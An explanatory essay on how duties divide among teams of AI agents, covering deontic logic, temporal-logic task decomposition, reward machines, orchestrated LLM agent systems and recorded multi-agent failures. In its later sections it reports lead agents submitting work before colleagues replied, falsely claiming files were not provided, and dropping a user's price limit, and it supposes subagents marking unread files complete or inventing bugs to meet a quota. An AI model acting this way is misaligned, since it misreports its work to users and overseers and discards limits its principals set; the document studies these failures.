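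The reverse inference fails as well. Suppose only one of A and B needs to read file nine, and a second reading does no harm. For A, reading dominates skipping because it guarantees that the file is read. So A ought to read it, and so ought B. Yet the pair has no obligation to see to it that A reads the file, since B's reading would do just as well. Now suppose a second reading wastes a little money, so the result is worth 1 with one reader, 0.9 with two and 0 with none. Skipping is slightly better for each agent if the other reads, and reading is much better if the other skips. Neither agent now has an individual obligation, though the pair ought to see to it that exactly one of them reads the file.

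That result looks odd, and it shows a limit of the definition. Dominance ignores how likely the other agent is to act. An agent that thought B had an even chance of skipping file nine would do better to read the file, losing at most 0.1, than to risk losing the whole value. But better estimates of B's behavior can't solve the problem in the renaming case, where each agent's best choice depends on a choice the other hasn't made.

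### From the group's duty to each member's

Tamminga and Hindriks fill this gap with a second kind of individual duty, the *member obligation*, which is a duty to help ensure that the group does what it ought to do. They argue that, under certain assumptions, a group's obligation gives every member such a duty, even when no member has an individual obligation to bring about the result. They count this as support for *collectivism*, the view that group obligations don't reduce to individual ones, because a member obligation makes sense only if the group has an obligation. They treat a group as just a set of individuals. Wringe also argues that collective obligations explain some individual obligations and therefore don't reduce to them.

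A duty to help still doesn't settle whether A should rename the function, but a plan can. If A and B have agreed that both will rename it, and A can rely on B to do so, renaming it yields 10 and not renaming it yields 0. *Organizations and Collective Obligations* (Royakkers and Dignum, 2000) and *Collective Obligations and Agents* (Grossi, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) use plans to derive the members' duties from the group's duty. The group agrees on a plan that assigns tasks to particular agents or roles, and each agent then has a duty to carry out its own task. For the twelve files, the plan might assign four files to each agent and the final report to A. C would then have a duty to review file nine, which comes from the plan rather than from the user's instruction.

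Having a plan doesn't determine who is responsible for a failure, since C may never have received the plan. *Organizational Structure and Responsibility* analyses responsibility by combining the division of tasks with three features of an organisation: power, coordination and control. In the running example, power could be the orchestrator's ability to give C a task, coordination the channel through which C learns of it, and control B's job of checking C's work. If C skipped file nine and B didn't check, B might share the blame.

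The agents who must act can be entirely different from those who must answer for the outcome. *Group norms for multi-agent organisations* (Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos, 2016) represents a group norm with three sets of agents: those whom the norm addresses, those who must act on it, and those who are responsible if nobody does. A law that children under 16 must attend school addresses the children and requires them to act, but their parents are responsible if they don't. The norm must also specify whether the whole group, every member or only some members have to act.

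### Joint persistent goals

Tamminga and Hindriks study obligations at a single moment, so their model cannot represent an agent that discovers something halfway through a job. *Teamwork* (1991), by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, covers this case by describing what team members must want and believe over time.

They first define a *persistent goal* for one agent. The agent has a persistent goal to achieve p if it believes that p isn't yet true, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p is impossible, or that its reason for wanting p no longer holds.

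A team has a *joint persistent goal* to achieve p when three conditions hold:

1. The members mutually believe that p isn't yet true.
2. They mutually believe that all of them want p to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is true, impossible or no longer worth achieving, they go on mutually believing that each of them has p as a *weak goal*.

*Mutual belief* means that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. A member has p as a *weak goal* if it is still trying to achieve p, or if it has found out that p is true, impossible or pointless and is now trying to make this mutually believed. A member that discovers the job is over can therefore stop working on it but still has to tell the others.

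Separate persistent goals don't have this effect. Suppose A, B and C each have a persistent goal that the user should receive a report of two bugs. A sends the report, believes its goal has been achieved, and stops. Nothing in that goal requires B and C to know, so they keep searching. Discovering that the goal is impossible can do more damage. If C finds that file nine is corrupted and unreadable, C gives up, while A may wait indefinitely for C's review before sending the report. These failures can happen even if each agent knows that the others have the same goal. An agent that also wanted to save its colleagues' time would tell them, but that is an additional goal, which it may not have. A joint persistent goal includes the need to tell them.

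This is a claim about goals, not obligation. If A stops without telling the others, it may have broken no rule, but the three agents didn't have a joint persistent goal. A real team also can't guarantee full mutual belief when messages can get lost, because A can't be sure that B received its message, and B can't be sure that A knows the message arrived. In practice, a team would have to settle for something weaker, such as a message and an acknowledgement.

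### Using these ideas in instructions to AI agents

A user can apply the legal categories by stating what each agent owes and when the duty ends. "Any of you may review file nine, and once one of you has reviewed it, the others need not" describes a solidary duty. "A must review files 1–4 and has no duty to review the rest" describes a divided one. Spelling out the effect is safer than writing "jointly", which lawyers use in many senses. A developer can set a default for instructions that don't specify which kind of duty applies.

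The solidary default works less well for agents than for borrowers, though. A bank picks a debtor and demands payment, but a user who addresses three agents at once usually doesn't pick one, so the demand has to come from elsewhere. In many systems, the orchestrator would make it.

Cohen and Levesque's requirement is also easy to write as an instruction: "If you find that the job is finished, impossible or no longer needed, tell the other agents before you stop, and ask them to confirm." An agent may ignore this instruction, as it may any other.

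Recourse and compensation don't carry over to AI agents in the same way. D gets 45 back from E because E has money and a court can make it pay. If A reviews C's four files as well as its own, it can't recover the effort from C, and the user or developer pays for the extra tokens. C also can't compensate the user for a bug it missed. Any payment would have to come from a person or company, and UNIDROIT's rules would divide it among several of them only if they had contracted to owe the user the same obligation.

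## Writing team tasks and individual tasks in formal languages

Engineers who plan for teams of robots often write the task as a formula, because a formula has exactly one meaning and a program can check whether a plan satisfies it. A common language for this is *linear temporal logic*, or LTL. It describes a *run*, which is a sequence of steps, and at each step a basic statement such as "C has reviewed file nine" is either true or false. LTL combines such statements with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and with operators about time:

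- G p ("always p") means that p is true at this step and every later one.
- F p ("eventually p") means that p is true at this step or some later one.
- p U q ("p until q") means that q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that.

For example, G ¬(a file is missing) forbids the agents from deleting a file at any point in the job, while F (the user has a report) requires only that the user have a report at some point.

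### One formula for the team, three for the agents

Suppose that A, B and C must review the twelve files and that A sends the report. (The two bugs can be left out for now.) Let d(i, k) mean "agent i has reviewed file k", and let s mean "A has sent the report". The team's task is then

φ_team = (¬s U D) ∧ F s

where D means that at least one agent has reviewed each file:

D = (d(A,1) ∨ d(B,1) ∨ d(C,1)) ∧ … ∧ (d(A,12) ∨ d(B,12) ∨ d(C,12))

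In words, A must not send the report until every file has had a reviewer, and must send it eventually. If the user gives each agent four files instead, there are three formulas:

- φ_A = (¬s U (d(A,1) ∧ … ∧ d(A,4))) ∧ F s
- φ_B = F (d(B,5) ∧ … ∧ d(B,8))
- φ_C = F (d(C,9) ∧ … ∧ d(C,12))

Neither version implies the other, as two runs show:

| Run | φ_team | φ_A | φ_B | φ_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reviews all twelve files and sends the report, while B and C do nothing | True | True | False | False |
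| A reviews files 1–4 and sends the report, then B and C review their files | False | True | True | True |

In the second run, every agent does its own job, but the user gets a report that covers only a third of the files. The individual formulas don't ensure that the report comes after all the reviews. The formula φ_A mentions only A's own files, so it can't require A to wait for B and C. The three formulas would be enough if the team only had to review every file and send a report at some point, in any order.

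### Agents with their own formulas and a shared one

A planner can also handle individual and team tasks together. *Cooperative Task Planning of Multi-Agent Systems Under Timed Temporal Specifications* (Nikou, Tumova and Dimarogonas, 2015) gives each robot its own formula and the team another. The logic includes time limits, so F≤6 p means that p must hold within 6 time units. The planner first finds, separately for each robot, the runs that satisfy its formula, then searches combinations of these runs for one that also satisfies the team formula.

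The planner checks each robot's formula on that robot's own run, and the team formula on a collective run that merges them all. The same behavior can satisfy a rule on a robot's own run but break it on the collective run, because the collective run gains an entry whenever any robot finishes a move. In a simplified version of an example from Nikou and colleagues, a robot must not be in the red region at two successive entries. Its own run has it in the red region at time 2.5 and elsewhere at 4.5, so it complies. The collective run has an extra entry at 3.0, when another robot finished a move and the first robot was still in the red region, so the rule fails on that run.

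Individual duties can also slow the team down. In another of their examples, two robots must meet within 30 time units, and each must also recharge, the first within 6 units and the second within 12. The planner has them recharge at times 6 and 8 and meet at 14. If they had met before recharging, they could have finished everything by time 10, but the first robot would have recharged at time 9 and missed its deadline.

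Sometimes the formulas conflict. Suppose file nine contains personal data, each agent's own formula forbids opening such files, and the team formula requires a review of all twelve files. No run satisfies all four formulas. The method has no ranking of the formulas, so it finds no plan, and a person has to decide which formula to relax.

Tumova and Dimarogonas (2016) use no team formula in *Decomposition of Multi-Agent Planning under Distributed Motion and Task LTL Specifications*. Each robot has one formula for where it goes and another for its task, and the task formula can require help from other robots. In their example, the first robot must repeatedly load with help from both of the others, then unload with help from one of them. The third robot's task formula is "assist or don't assist", which is always true. It must still assist with every load because the first robot's formula requires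 it, even though this duty doesn't appear in the third robot's own formulas.

In this system, a robot's task formula depends on the other robots only at moments when that robot is providing a service. The same formula can therefore be true for one robot and false for another. For example, "A is always reviewing" is true from A's point of view if A never does anything except review, but false from B's if A is idle at a moment when B is working. This lets the robots plan much of their work separately. For three robots in a space of 100 cells, the largest structure the planner had to search had about 15,000 states, compared with up to 30 million for a standard central planner.

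### Counting agents without naming them

Formulas that name every agent become unwieldy in large teams. If a job needs any ten agents from a team of 100, there are about 17 trillion possible groups to list. Counting formulas avoid this by specifying how many agents are needed and leaving open which ones, much as the cumulative reading does.

Leahy, Jones and Vasile (2020), in *Fast Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Heterogeneous Teams*, use a counting language called *Capability Temporal Logic*, or CaTL. It sets exact times, unlike the earlier counting temporal logics of Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay. Its basic unit is a task T = (d, π, cp), where d is a number of steps, π is a label for one or more regions, and cp(c) is the minimum number of agents with capability c. A team satisfies T at time t if

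n_{q,c}(τ) ≥ cp(c) for every step τ from t to t + d − 1, every region q with the label π, and every required capability c

where n_{q,c}(τ) is the number of agents with capability c in region q at step τ.

If the regions are files, one such task is "at least two agents that know cryptography must be in file nine for five steps". If agents A, B and C all know cryptography, the pair in the file can change from step to step. A and B could be there at step 1, B and C at steps 2 and 3, and A and C at steps 4 and 5. The team then satisfies the formula, although no agent has spent all five steps on the file. A user who wants two complete reviews needs a formula that tracks each agent separately.

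### Splitting a team formula

Planning for a whole team at once is slow, so Leahy and colleagues split both the formula and the team. Their example is

ψ = (T₁ ∨ T₂) ∧ (T₃ U[a,b) (T₄ ∧ T₅))

This requires T₁ or T₂, and also requires T₃ to hold until T₄ and T₅ hold together, at some time from a up to but not including b. The method has four steps:

1. *Draw the syntax tree.* The "and" in the middle of ψ is the root, the other operators are branches, and the five tasks are the leaves.
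2. *Assign agents to tasks.* A solver looks for an assignment that gives every task it keeps enough capable agents. Where there is an "or", it picks one side. Among the assignments that work, it prefers those in which different branches use different agents, especially near the root.
3. *Rewrite the formula.* If the solver picked T₁, the program drops T₂. It replaces the "until" part with G[0,b) T₃ ∧ F[a,b) (T₄ ∧ T₅), and then replaces F[a,b) (T₄ ∧ T₅) with G[a,b) T₄ ∧ G[a,b) T₅. It makes these replacements only where the branches share no agents.
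4. *Cut at the root.* Each part becomes a separate formula with its own subteam, and a planner solves the parts in parallel.

The result is four formulas: T₁, G[0,b) T₃, G[a,b) T₄ and G[a,b) T₅. Together they imply ψ, because each replacement is stricter than what it replaces. For example, if T₃ holds throughout [0,b), it also holds until T₄ and T₅ do. One subteam also can't break another's formula, because CaTL has no "not" and sets only minimum numbers of agents, so extra agents do no harm. If CaTL allowed a rule such as "at most one agent may edit file nine", two subteams could each comply and still break the rule together.

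The paper's propositions show that if every part has enough capable agents, the original formula does too. They do not show that those agents can reach their regions in time. A team that could have satisfied ψ may even be unable to satisfy the stricter parts.

Leahy and colleagues tested the method on ψ in a grid of 25 regions, with 100 random trials for each team size and a limit of 120 seconds. The table gives average times in seconds, including splitting. The "most robust plan" leaves the most spare agents where the team is most stretched.

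| Agents | First plan, whole formula | First plan, split | Most robust plan, whole formula | Most robust plan, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 7.81 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 3.51 | 3.38 | 120 | 5.42 |
| 30 | 5.30 | 2.56 | 120 | 22.58 |
| 40 | 6.56 | 7.43 | 120 | 120 |
| 50 | 20.65 | 11.78 | 120 | 120 |

Splitting usually helped, but by varying amounts, and with 40 agents it made the first plan slower. It also reduced robustness. When the planner searched for the most robust plan, the whole-formula plans had an average of 0.79 to 0.89 spare agents at the tightest point. The split plans had almost none, except with 50 agents, where the average was 0.33. With no spare agent, losing a single robot can make a task fail.

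Some formulas can't be split without changing their meaning. Take the function that A and B have to rename in two files, where the program crashes if only one file has the new name. To avoid a crash, they must save their changes at the same step:

F (A saves ∧ B saves)

Suppose that each agent saves once, and that a formula α about A alone and a formula β about B alone together meant the same as this one. If both agents save at step 3, the team succeeds, so α must be true when A saves at step 3. The team also succeeds if both save at step 8, so β must be true when B saves at step 8. But then α and β are both true when A saves at step 3 and B at step 8, even though the program is broken for five steps. So no such pair of formulas exists. The rewriting in step 3 of the method would split the formula only by making both agents save at every step of the time window.

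### Reward machines for teams

The planners above need a model of the world in advance. Agents that learn by trial and error can instead get their reward from a formal task description. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a team's task with a *reward machine*, a finite automaton made up of states and rules for moving between them. Each state is a stage of the task, and events in the world trigger the moves. The machine gives a reward of 1 for the move that completes the task and 0 for every other move.

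In the main example, coloured barriers block three agents, here called A, B and C. A presses a yellow button, which lets B through to a green one. B presses the green button, which lets C through. B and C then stand on a red button together, which lets A through to the goal. The team's machine has eight states.

Each agent has a list of the events it can observe. For A, these are the yellow button, the red button and reaching the goal. To build A's local machine, the program merges any two states linked by an event A doesn't observe, then keeps merging until no event leads from one merged state to two different ones. The result is the *projection* of the team's machine onto A's events. It has only four states, and A's task becomes "press yellow, wait for red, go to the goal". Everything B and C do in between is merged into a single state.

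The designer then has to check whether the local machines together reproduce the team's task. The first step is to combine them into one machine, their *parallel composition*, which *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) defines for two machines. A state of the combined machine is a pair of local states, an event moves each local machine that has a rule for it at that point, and the task is complete when both local tasks are. The second step is to check that the combined machine and the team's machine are *bisimilar*, meaning that each can match every move and reward of the other. Neary and colleagues prove that if the two are bisimilar, a sequence of events completes the team's task exactly when each agent's view of it completes that agent's own task. A standard algorithm can check for bisimilarity.

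The twelve-file task fails this test if A observes too little. Suppose the team's machine requires "A finished", "B finished" and "C finished" in any order, followed by "A sent the report". If A observes only its own two events, its local task is "finish, then send". The local machines accept a run in which A sends the report before B and C have finished, but the team's machine doesn't. The same failure appears in the second run of the first table. Neary and colleagues suggest adding events to the agents' lists and checking again. Here, A would need to observe "B finished" and "C finished", so B and C would have to tell A when they are done.

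Passing the test doesn't mean that the team is likely to succeed. If V is the team's probability of completing the task and V₁ to V_N are the agents' probabilities of completing their own parts, then

max(0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)) ≤ V ≤ min(V₁, …, V_N)

If three agents each succeed with probability 0.9, the team's probability of success is between 0.7 and 0.9. With ten such agents, the range is 0 to 0.9, so high individual success rates guarantee very little about a large team's success.

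In training, each agent practises alone with the reward from its local machine. When it reaches an event that it shares with other agents, the program simulates their confirmation with probability 0.3. In a task where two agents had to meet, this method learned more than ten times faster than a single learner that controlled both agents, though a hierarchical method did slightly better. With ten agents, it was the only one of the three methods tested that learned to complete the task within the allowed training. But the tests used small grid worlds, and a person wrote the machine and the event lists. The simulated confirmation also always came eventually, so the agents got no practice with a teammate that fails.

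### Translating instructions into formulas

All of these methods need someone who can write the formula or the machine. Most users can't, so researchers have language models translate ordinary instructions. In *NL2HLTL2PLAN* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), one model breaks an instruction into a tree of subtasks and a second model turns these into LTL formulas, which set out what must happen and in what order. A planner then decides which robot does what. According to *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025), getting robots to carry out a team-level command without such a central planner, and to adjust as they go, was still an open challenge.

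Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, tested how well LLMs translate natural language into ATL*, a logic that names groups of agents. The formula ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F p means that A and B together have a strategy that eventually brings about p, whatever other agents do. If p is "both files have the new name", this formula is true but ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F p is false, because B might not rename its file.

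The researchers wrote 1,100 sentences with their correct formulas and kept 218 of them for the main test. GPT-5.4, with a few examples in its prompt, got about 14% wrong. The best of the small open models they trained on the task got about 16% wrong, a difference too small to show which model is better.

The models did much worse on the 31 test sentences that the researchers had labeled as having both a distributive and a collective reading. To get credit, a model had to give a formula for each reading. GPT-5.4 got 32% of these sentences wrong and the best small model 37%, while two other trained models got 67% and 73% wrong. The models usually failed by merging the two readings or leaving one out. With so few sentences, each figure could be off by about 17 percentage points. Another language model did much of the marking, and it agreed with human experts on only 82% of the translations the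 experts checked.

Some of the answer key is also debatable. For the test sentence "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area", the key requires a formula for each rover separately and another for the rovers as a group. But a subject with "every" normally doesn't allow a group reading, as Kratzer's example of the copy editors illustrates, and "it" refers to one rover at a time. A model that gave only the distributive formula would fail on this sentence, although many linguists would accept its answer. So the error rates on these 31 sentences may partly measure disagreement with the key.

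A user who can't read a formula can't easily tell when it is wrong. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that even a grammatically valid formula may not match what the user meant. It considers having a model explain which part of the formula comes from which part of the instruction, or having a tool draw the formula as a timeline. For a team task, showing the user a few sample runs that the formula allows would also help. If A reviews all twelve files in one of these runs while B and C do nothing, the user can object without knowing any logic.

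## Handing out work in teams of language-model agents

Roboticists were dividing jobs among machines long before language models could do such work. Brian Gerkey and Maja Matarić's 2004 paper *A Formal Analysis and Taxonomy of Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* separates *single-robot tasks*, which need exactly one robot, from *multi-robot tasks*, which can need several at once. It also separates robots that can do only one task at a time from robots that can do several, and assignments for the present from schedules for future tasks.

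If each robot does one task and each task needs one robot, a computer can quickly find the best assignment for the present moment. If tasks need several robots, the planner has to choose among groups, and no known method quickly finds the best way to divide the robots in every case. Three robots can form 7 groups, counting groups of one, and sixteen can form 65,535.

A robot needs help when a box is too heavy for it, but language-model agents rarely have such a clear reason to work together. One agent could probably read twelve files by itself, given enough time. It needs another agent only if it lacks permission to open a file, the files don't fit in its *context window* (the text a model can take in at once), or its work needs an independent check. So the job itself seldom determines whether the agents should do it together or each do all of it.

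An older method lets the agents help decide who does what. In the *contract net protocol*, which Reid Smith published in 1980, agents bid for tasks:

1. A *manager* announces a task, with a short description, the conditions for bidding, what a bid must contain and a deadline.
2. Agents that are free and eligible send bids.
3. The manager awards the task to the best bidder, which becomes the *contractor*.
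4. The contractor does the work and reports back. It can also split the task and announce the parts itself.

The award gives each task an owner, but awarding tasks one at a time can be wasteful. Suppose agent A would need 10 minutes to review the parser and 12 to review the tests, while agent B would need 15 and 40. If the manager announces the parser first, A wins it, leaving B with the tests, and the work takes a total of 50 minutes instead of the 27 it would take with the assignments swapped.

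Bidding also depends on agents knowing what they can do, because an agent that wrongly believes it can't do a task won't bid for it. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, describe an agent that claimed it couldn't fetch web pages because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched them with a shell script.

### From the request to the report

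Many current systems skip the bidding and let an orchestrator assign the work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how this works in the company's Research feature. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window, so it won't lose the plan if the conversation gets too long. It then creates subagents, which search separately and return their findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether to start another round. At the end, a separate agent adds the citations.

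If a system like this received the instruction about the twelve files, "together or each" would come up at four points:

- *Reading the request.* The orchestrator has to choose between 12 and 36 file reviews, and between two bugs and six, or ask the user.
- *Writing the delegations.* If the orchestrator copies the user's sentence into three separate prompts, "you" becomes singular. Each subagent is then told to review all twelve files and report two bugs, so copying imposes the distributive reading whether or not the user meant it.
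- *Doing the work.* If A finds two bugs in file one, someone has to decide whether B and C should carry on.
- *Combining the results.* The orchestrator can pass on every bug, or it can remove duplicates and choose two.

In Anthropic's 2025 system, the lead agent waited for all the subagents in a round to finish and couldn't steer them in the meantime. The subagents also couldn't coordinate with each other. Their initial instructions therefore had to include whatever they needed to know about each other's work.

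A team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. Teams did especially well on questions that split into independent searches, such as naming the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. But teams used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. On a separate browsing benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the team's advantage may have come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work well.

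### Duplicated and missed work

At first, Anthropic let the lead agent give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The company then taught the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It found that without these details, subagents duplicate work, leave gaps or fail to find what they need.

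Early versions of Anthropic's system also created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic added rules of thumb to the prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as a web search) for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Anthropic presents these changes as lessons from building the product and doesn't report how much duplication each one removed.

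A team can also divide up work without an orchestrator. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Carlini described having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. In two weeks, and for just under $20,000, they produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

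Each agent chose its own next task and claimed it by creating a text file in a shared folder, with a name such as "parse_if_statement". It deleted the file when it finished the task. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system for the shared code forced the second to choose another.

The agents could work in parallel while hundreds of independent tests were failing, because each could fix a different one. The Linux kernel, however, was effectively one large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Stricter locks would not have solved this, because fifteen agents would have had to wait while one fixed the only visible bug.

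Carlini solved the problem by changing the test. Each agent now compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the team's own compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in that selection. If it failed, the agent could switch more files to GCC to narrow down the cause. Different selections exposed different bugs, so the agents could work in parallel again.

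Some bugs appeared only when the team's compiler handled two particular files together, and finding them required another technique. Code review has a similar problem. If agents A, B and C each review four of twelve files, 18 of the 66 possible pairs fall within one agent's share, and no agent is assigned to read both files in the other 48. The team can review every file and still miss a bug in how two of them work together. Safety requirements that span several assignments can be missed in the same way.

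Random selection can also divide routine checks among agents without anyone assigning them. Carlini's agents had a fast test option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something, but samples differed between machines. Sixteen independent 10% samples would cover about 81% of the tests on average.

### Claiming and completing tasks in a current product

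Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a shared task list for teams of agents. As of October 2026, the feature is experimental and off by default. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, one agent leads the team and creates the tasks, each of which is pending, in progress or completed. The lead can assign a task to a teammate, or a teammate that finishes a task can claim the next free one. A file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task at once.

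A task can also depend on other tasks. For the twelve files, the lead could create three review tasks and a fourth, "write the report", that depends on all of them. No teammate could claim the fourth task until the other three were complete. That would prevent A from sending the report before B and C had finished, which the separate formulas in the previous section allowed.

But the report task becomes available even if C marks its review as completed without opening file nine. A user can guard against this with a *hook*, a program that Claude Code runs whenever an agent tries to mark a task as completed. The hook can block the change and send the agent feedback. For instance, it could check the record of opened files, although this wouldn't show whether C had read file nine carefully.

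Locks can also cause problems, as Cursor found when its agents held them for too long. A lock keeps other agents off a task, but it doesn't ensure that the agent holding it makes progress.

For code review, Anthropic suggests dividing the work by question instead of by file. One teammate looks for security problems, one for slow code and one for missing tests, and the lead combines their findings. With the twelve files, this could take 36 file readings, as on the distributive reading, but the agents wouldn't repeat each other's work because each would look for something different. Any two files would also have at least one reader in common. However, other kinds of bugs might not be assigned to any teammate.

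Teammates don't inherit the lead's conversation. If the user wrote "do this together" three messages ago, teammates B and C won't know unless the lead includes it in their instructions. A teammate can be asked to plan before it starts, but Claude Code approves the plan automatically, without review by the lead, so this step won't reveal a conflict if B and C both plan to change the same function.

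### Failures in recorded runs

Developers' accounts show what can go wrong, but not how often. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to count the failures. They collected more than 150 *traces*, which are complete records of a team's messages and actions, from five multi-agent systems working on programming, mathematics and app-based tasks. Six human annotators identified 14 types of failure, in three groups, from what they saw in the traces rather than from a fixed list.

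Three of the annotators then tested whether they could apply the list consistently. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was only 0.24 in the first round. After they had revised the definitions together, it rose to 0.88. A language model, OpenAI's o1, then learned to label traces and reached 0.77 against the human experts. The version of the paper from April 2025 gives these shares of all the failures found in just over 200 traces:

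| Group | Types of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task or role description, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring a colleague's input, acting against one's own reasoning | 36.9% |
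| Verification | Ending too early, checking too little or not at all, checking incorrectly | 21.3% |

A revision from October 2025, with 1,642 traces that the language model mostly labelled, puts the shares at 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%.

The first group, which accounts for over 40% of failures, covers more than unclear instructions. Its largest type is repeating steps, at about 17% of all failures in the April version. An agent can repeat steps, or disobey its task description, even when its instructions are clear. Not asking for clarification is surely a sign of unclear instructions, but it is in the second group. The second group also includes failures that don't involve coordination. Acting against one's own reasoning, which a single agent can do alone, accounts for about 14% of all failures. Without it, the second group's share falls to about 23%.

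Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how the team is organised, so better models alone won't fix them. In one case study, clearer roles and a different team structure raised the success rate of ChatDev, a simulated software company, by 15.6 percentage points. But their evidence comes from systems running on GPT-4o and Claude 3. Six of these systems failed between 41% and 87% of their tasks, and those failure rates aren't reliable estimates for the models of 2026.

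Other researchers have since used the same list of failures on newer systems. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* applies it to adaptive teams of GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two open models. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three failed cases to the list. Two fitted well. The third, in which agents meant to reach a consensus settled on a midpoint between their estimates, didn't clearly match any one type.

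The closest test on leading current models is the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, who recorded more than 2,500 runs with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and others. It doesn't replicate Cemri and colleagues' shares, because the agents worked for different people or organisations and each held private information, but some of the failures are familiar. In the legal tasks, a lead agent had to write a document using files that its colleagues held. The lead usually asked for a missing file if the prompt named the colleague who had it. Otherwise it often contacted nobody, although it could look up every colleague in a directory. One lead described the others as "peer specialists with no role in this deliverable".

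Lead agents also routinely submitted their work before colleagues had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. Some reported that a file had not been provided when a colleague they had never contacted had it. Others changed a limit when passing on a task, for example by dropping a maximum price. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose such failures, so the runs don't measure how common they are in ordinary use. Still, the failures show that current models need explicit instructions about whom to ask and when to wait.

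### A bad and a good delegation

Suppose the orchestrator has decided that the user wants each file reviewed once and two bugs in total. A bad delegation, sent unchanged to all three subagents, would be:

> "Review the files and report two bugs."

A good one for C would be:

> "Read files 9–12 in full. Agent A has files 1–4 and agent B has files 5–8. You may open their files to follow a function call, but do not review them. Report every bug you find that makes the program crash, return a wrong result or expose private data, even if there are more than two. If you find none, report none. For each bug, give the file, the line and an input that triggers it. If you suspect a problem between one of your files and somebody else's, name both files. Mark each of your four files as fully read, partly read or unread. Stop when you have read all four or made 40 tool calls, whichever comes first. Send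 your report to the orchestrator, which will wait for all three reports, remove duplicates and choose two bugs for the user."

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Lists C's files and everyone else's | Two agents don't review file one while nobody reviews file nine |
| Defines a bug | C doesn't fill its report with spelling mistakes in comments |
| Asks for every bug, not two | C doesn't stop after two bugs in file nine, or invent a second to meet the quota |
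| Asks for the line and a triggering input | The orchestrator can check each bug and spot duplicates |
| Asks about problems between files | Somebody has a reason to look at the 48 pairs of files that cross the boundaries |
| Asks for the status of each file | "No bugs" can't be confused with "not read" |
| Sets a stopping condition | C neither stops at the first bug nor searches forever |
| Says who combines the reports, and when | C doesn't contact the user directly, and the orchestrator doesn't send the report early |

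The limit of 40 tool calls is a starting point that a developer would adjust after watching a few runs. Teaching slides from UT Austin also include a budget in a delegation's boundaries. Instructions about when to stop may need to be especially clear, because Zhang's survey of reinforcement learning for agent teams found no method, as of May 2026, that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

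The good version fits only one reading of the request. If the user wanted three independent reviews, each subagent would need all twelve files, and none should see the others' reports before finishing its own. The orchestrator would keep duplicate findings, because a bug that three agents found separately is more likely to be real.

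## Duties that no single agent is assigned

Even careful delegation can leave out a duty that belongs to the whole job. Suppose the program in the twelve files must keep its users' home addresses private. Agent A sees that file three writes addresses to a log, which is harmless if the log stays private. Agent B sees that file six publishes the log for debugging, which is harmless if the log contains nothing personal. Both agents can honestly report that their files are clean, and the program still leaks every address. Privacy is a property of the whole program, and no agent that reviews only some of the files is assigned to check it.

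*EAIR* (2026), a catalogue of risks in companies' multi-agent systems, includes the "verification vacuum", in which a required check has no clear owner along a chain of delegation and each agent's records point to somebody else. In its example, a difficult contract passes back and forth between procurement, legal and finance, and is signed although nobody has done the special review it needed. Adding a human signature at the end may not help. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that once agents produce decisions faster than people can check them, the people who authorise the decisions no longer understand them, even if every step runs correctly.

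### The seizure on the intercom

Psychologists have studied a related problem in people called *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to act less because others could act. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) tested it by staging a medical emergency.

Each of 72 students sat alone in a small room, believing that they were discussing college life with other students over an intercom. In fact the other voices were recordings. One voice mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, begging for help and choking before the sound cut off. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure, and stopped after six minutes. The main comparison involved 52 women:

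| Other bystanders the student believed were listening | Reported before the victim was cut off | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who believed she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, against 62% of those who believed there were four others.

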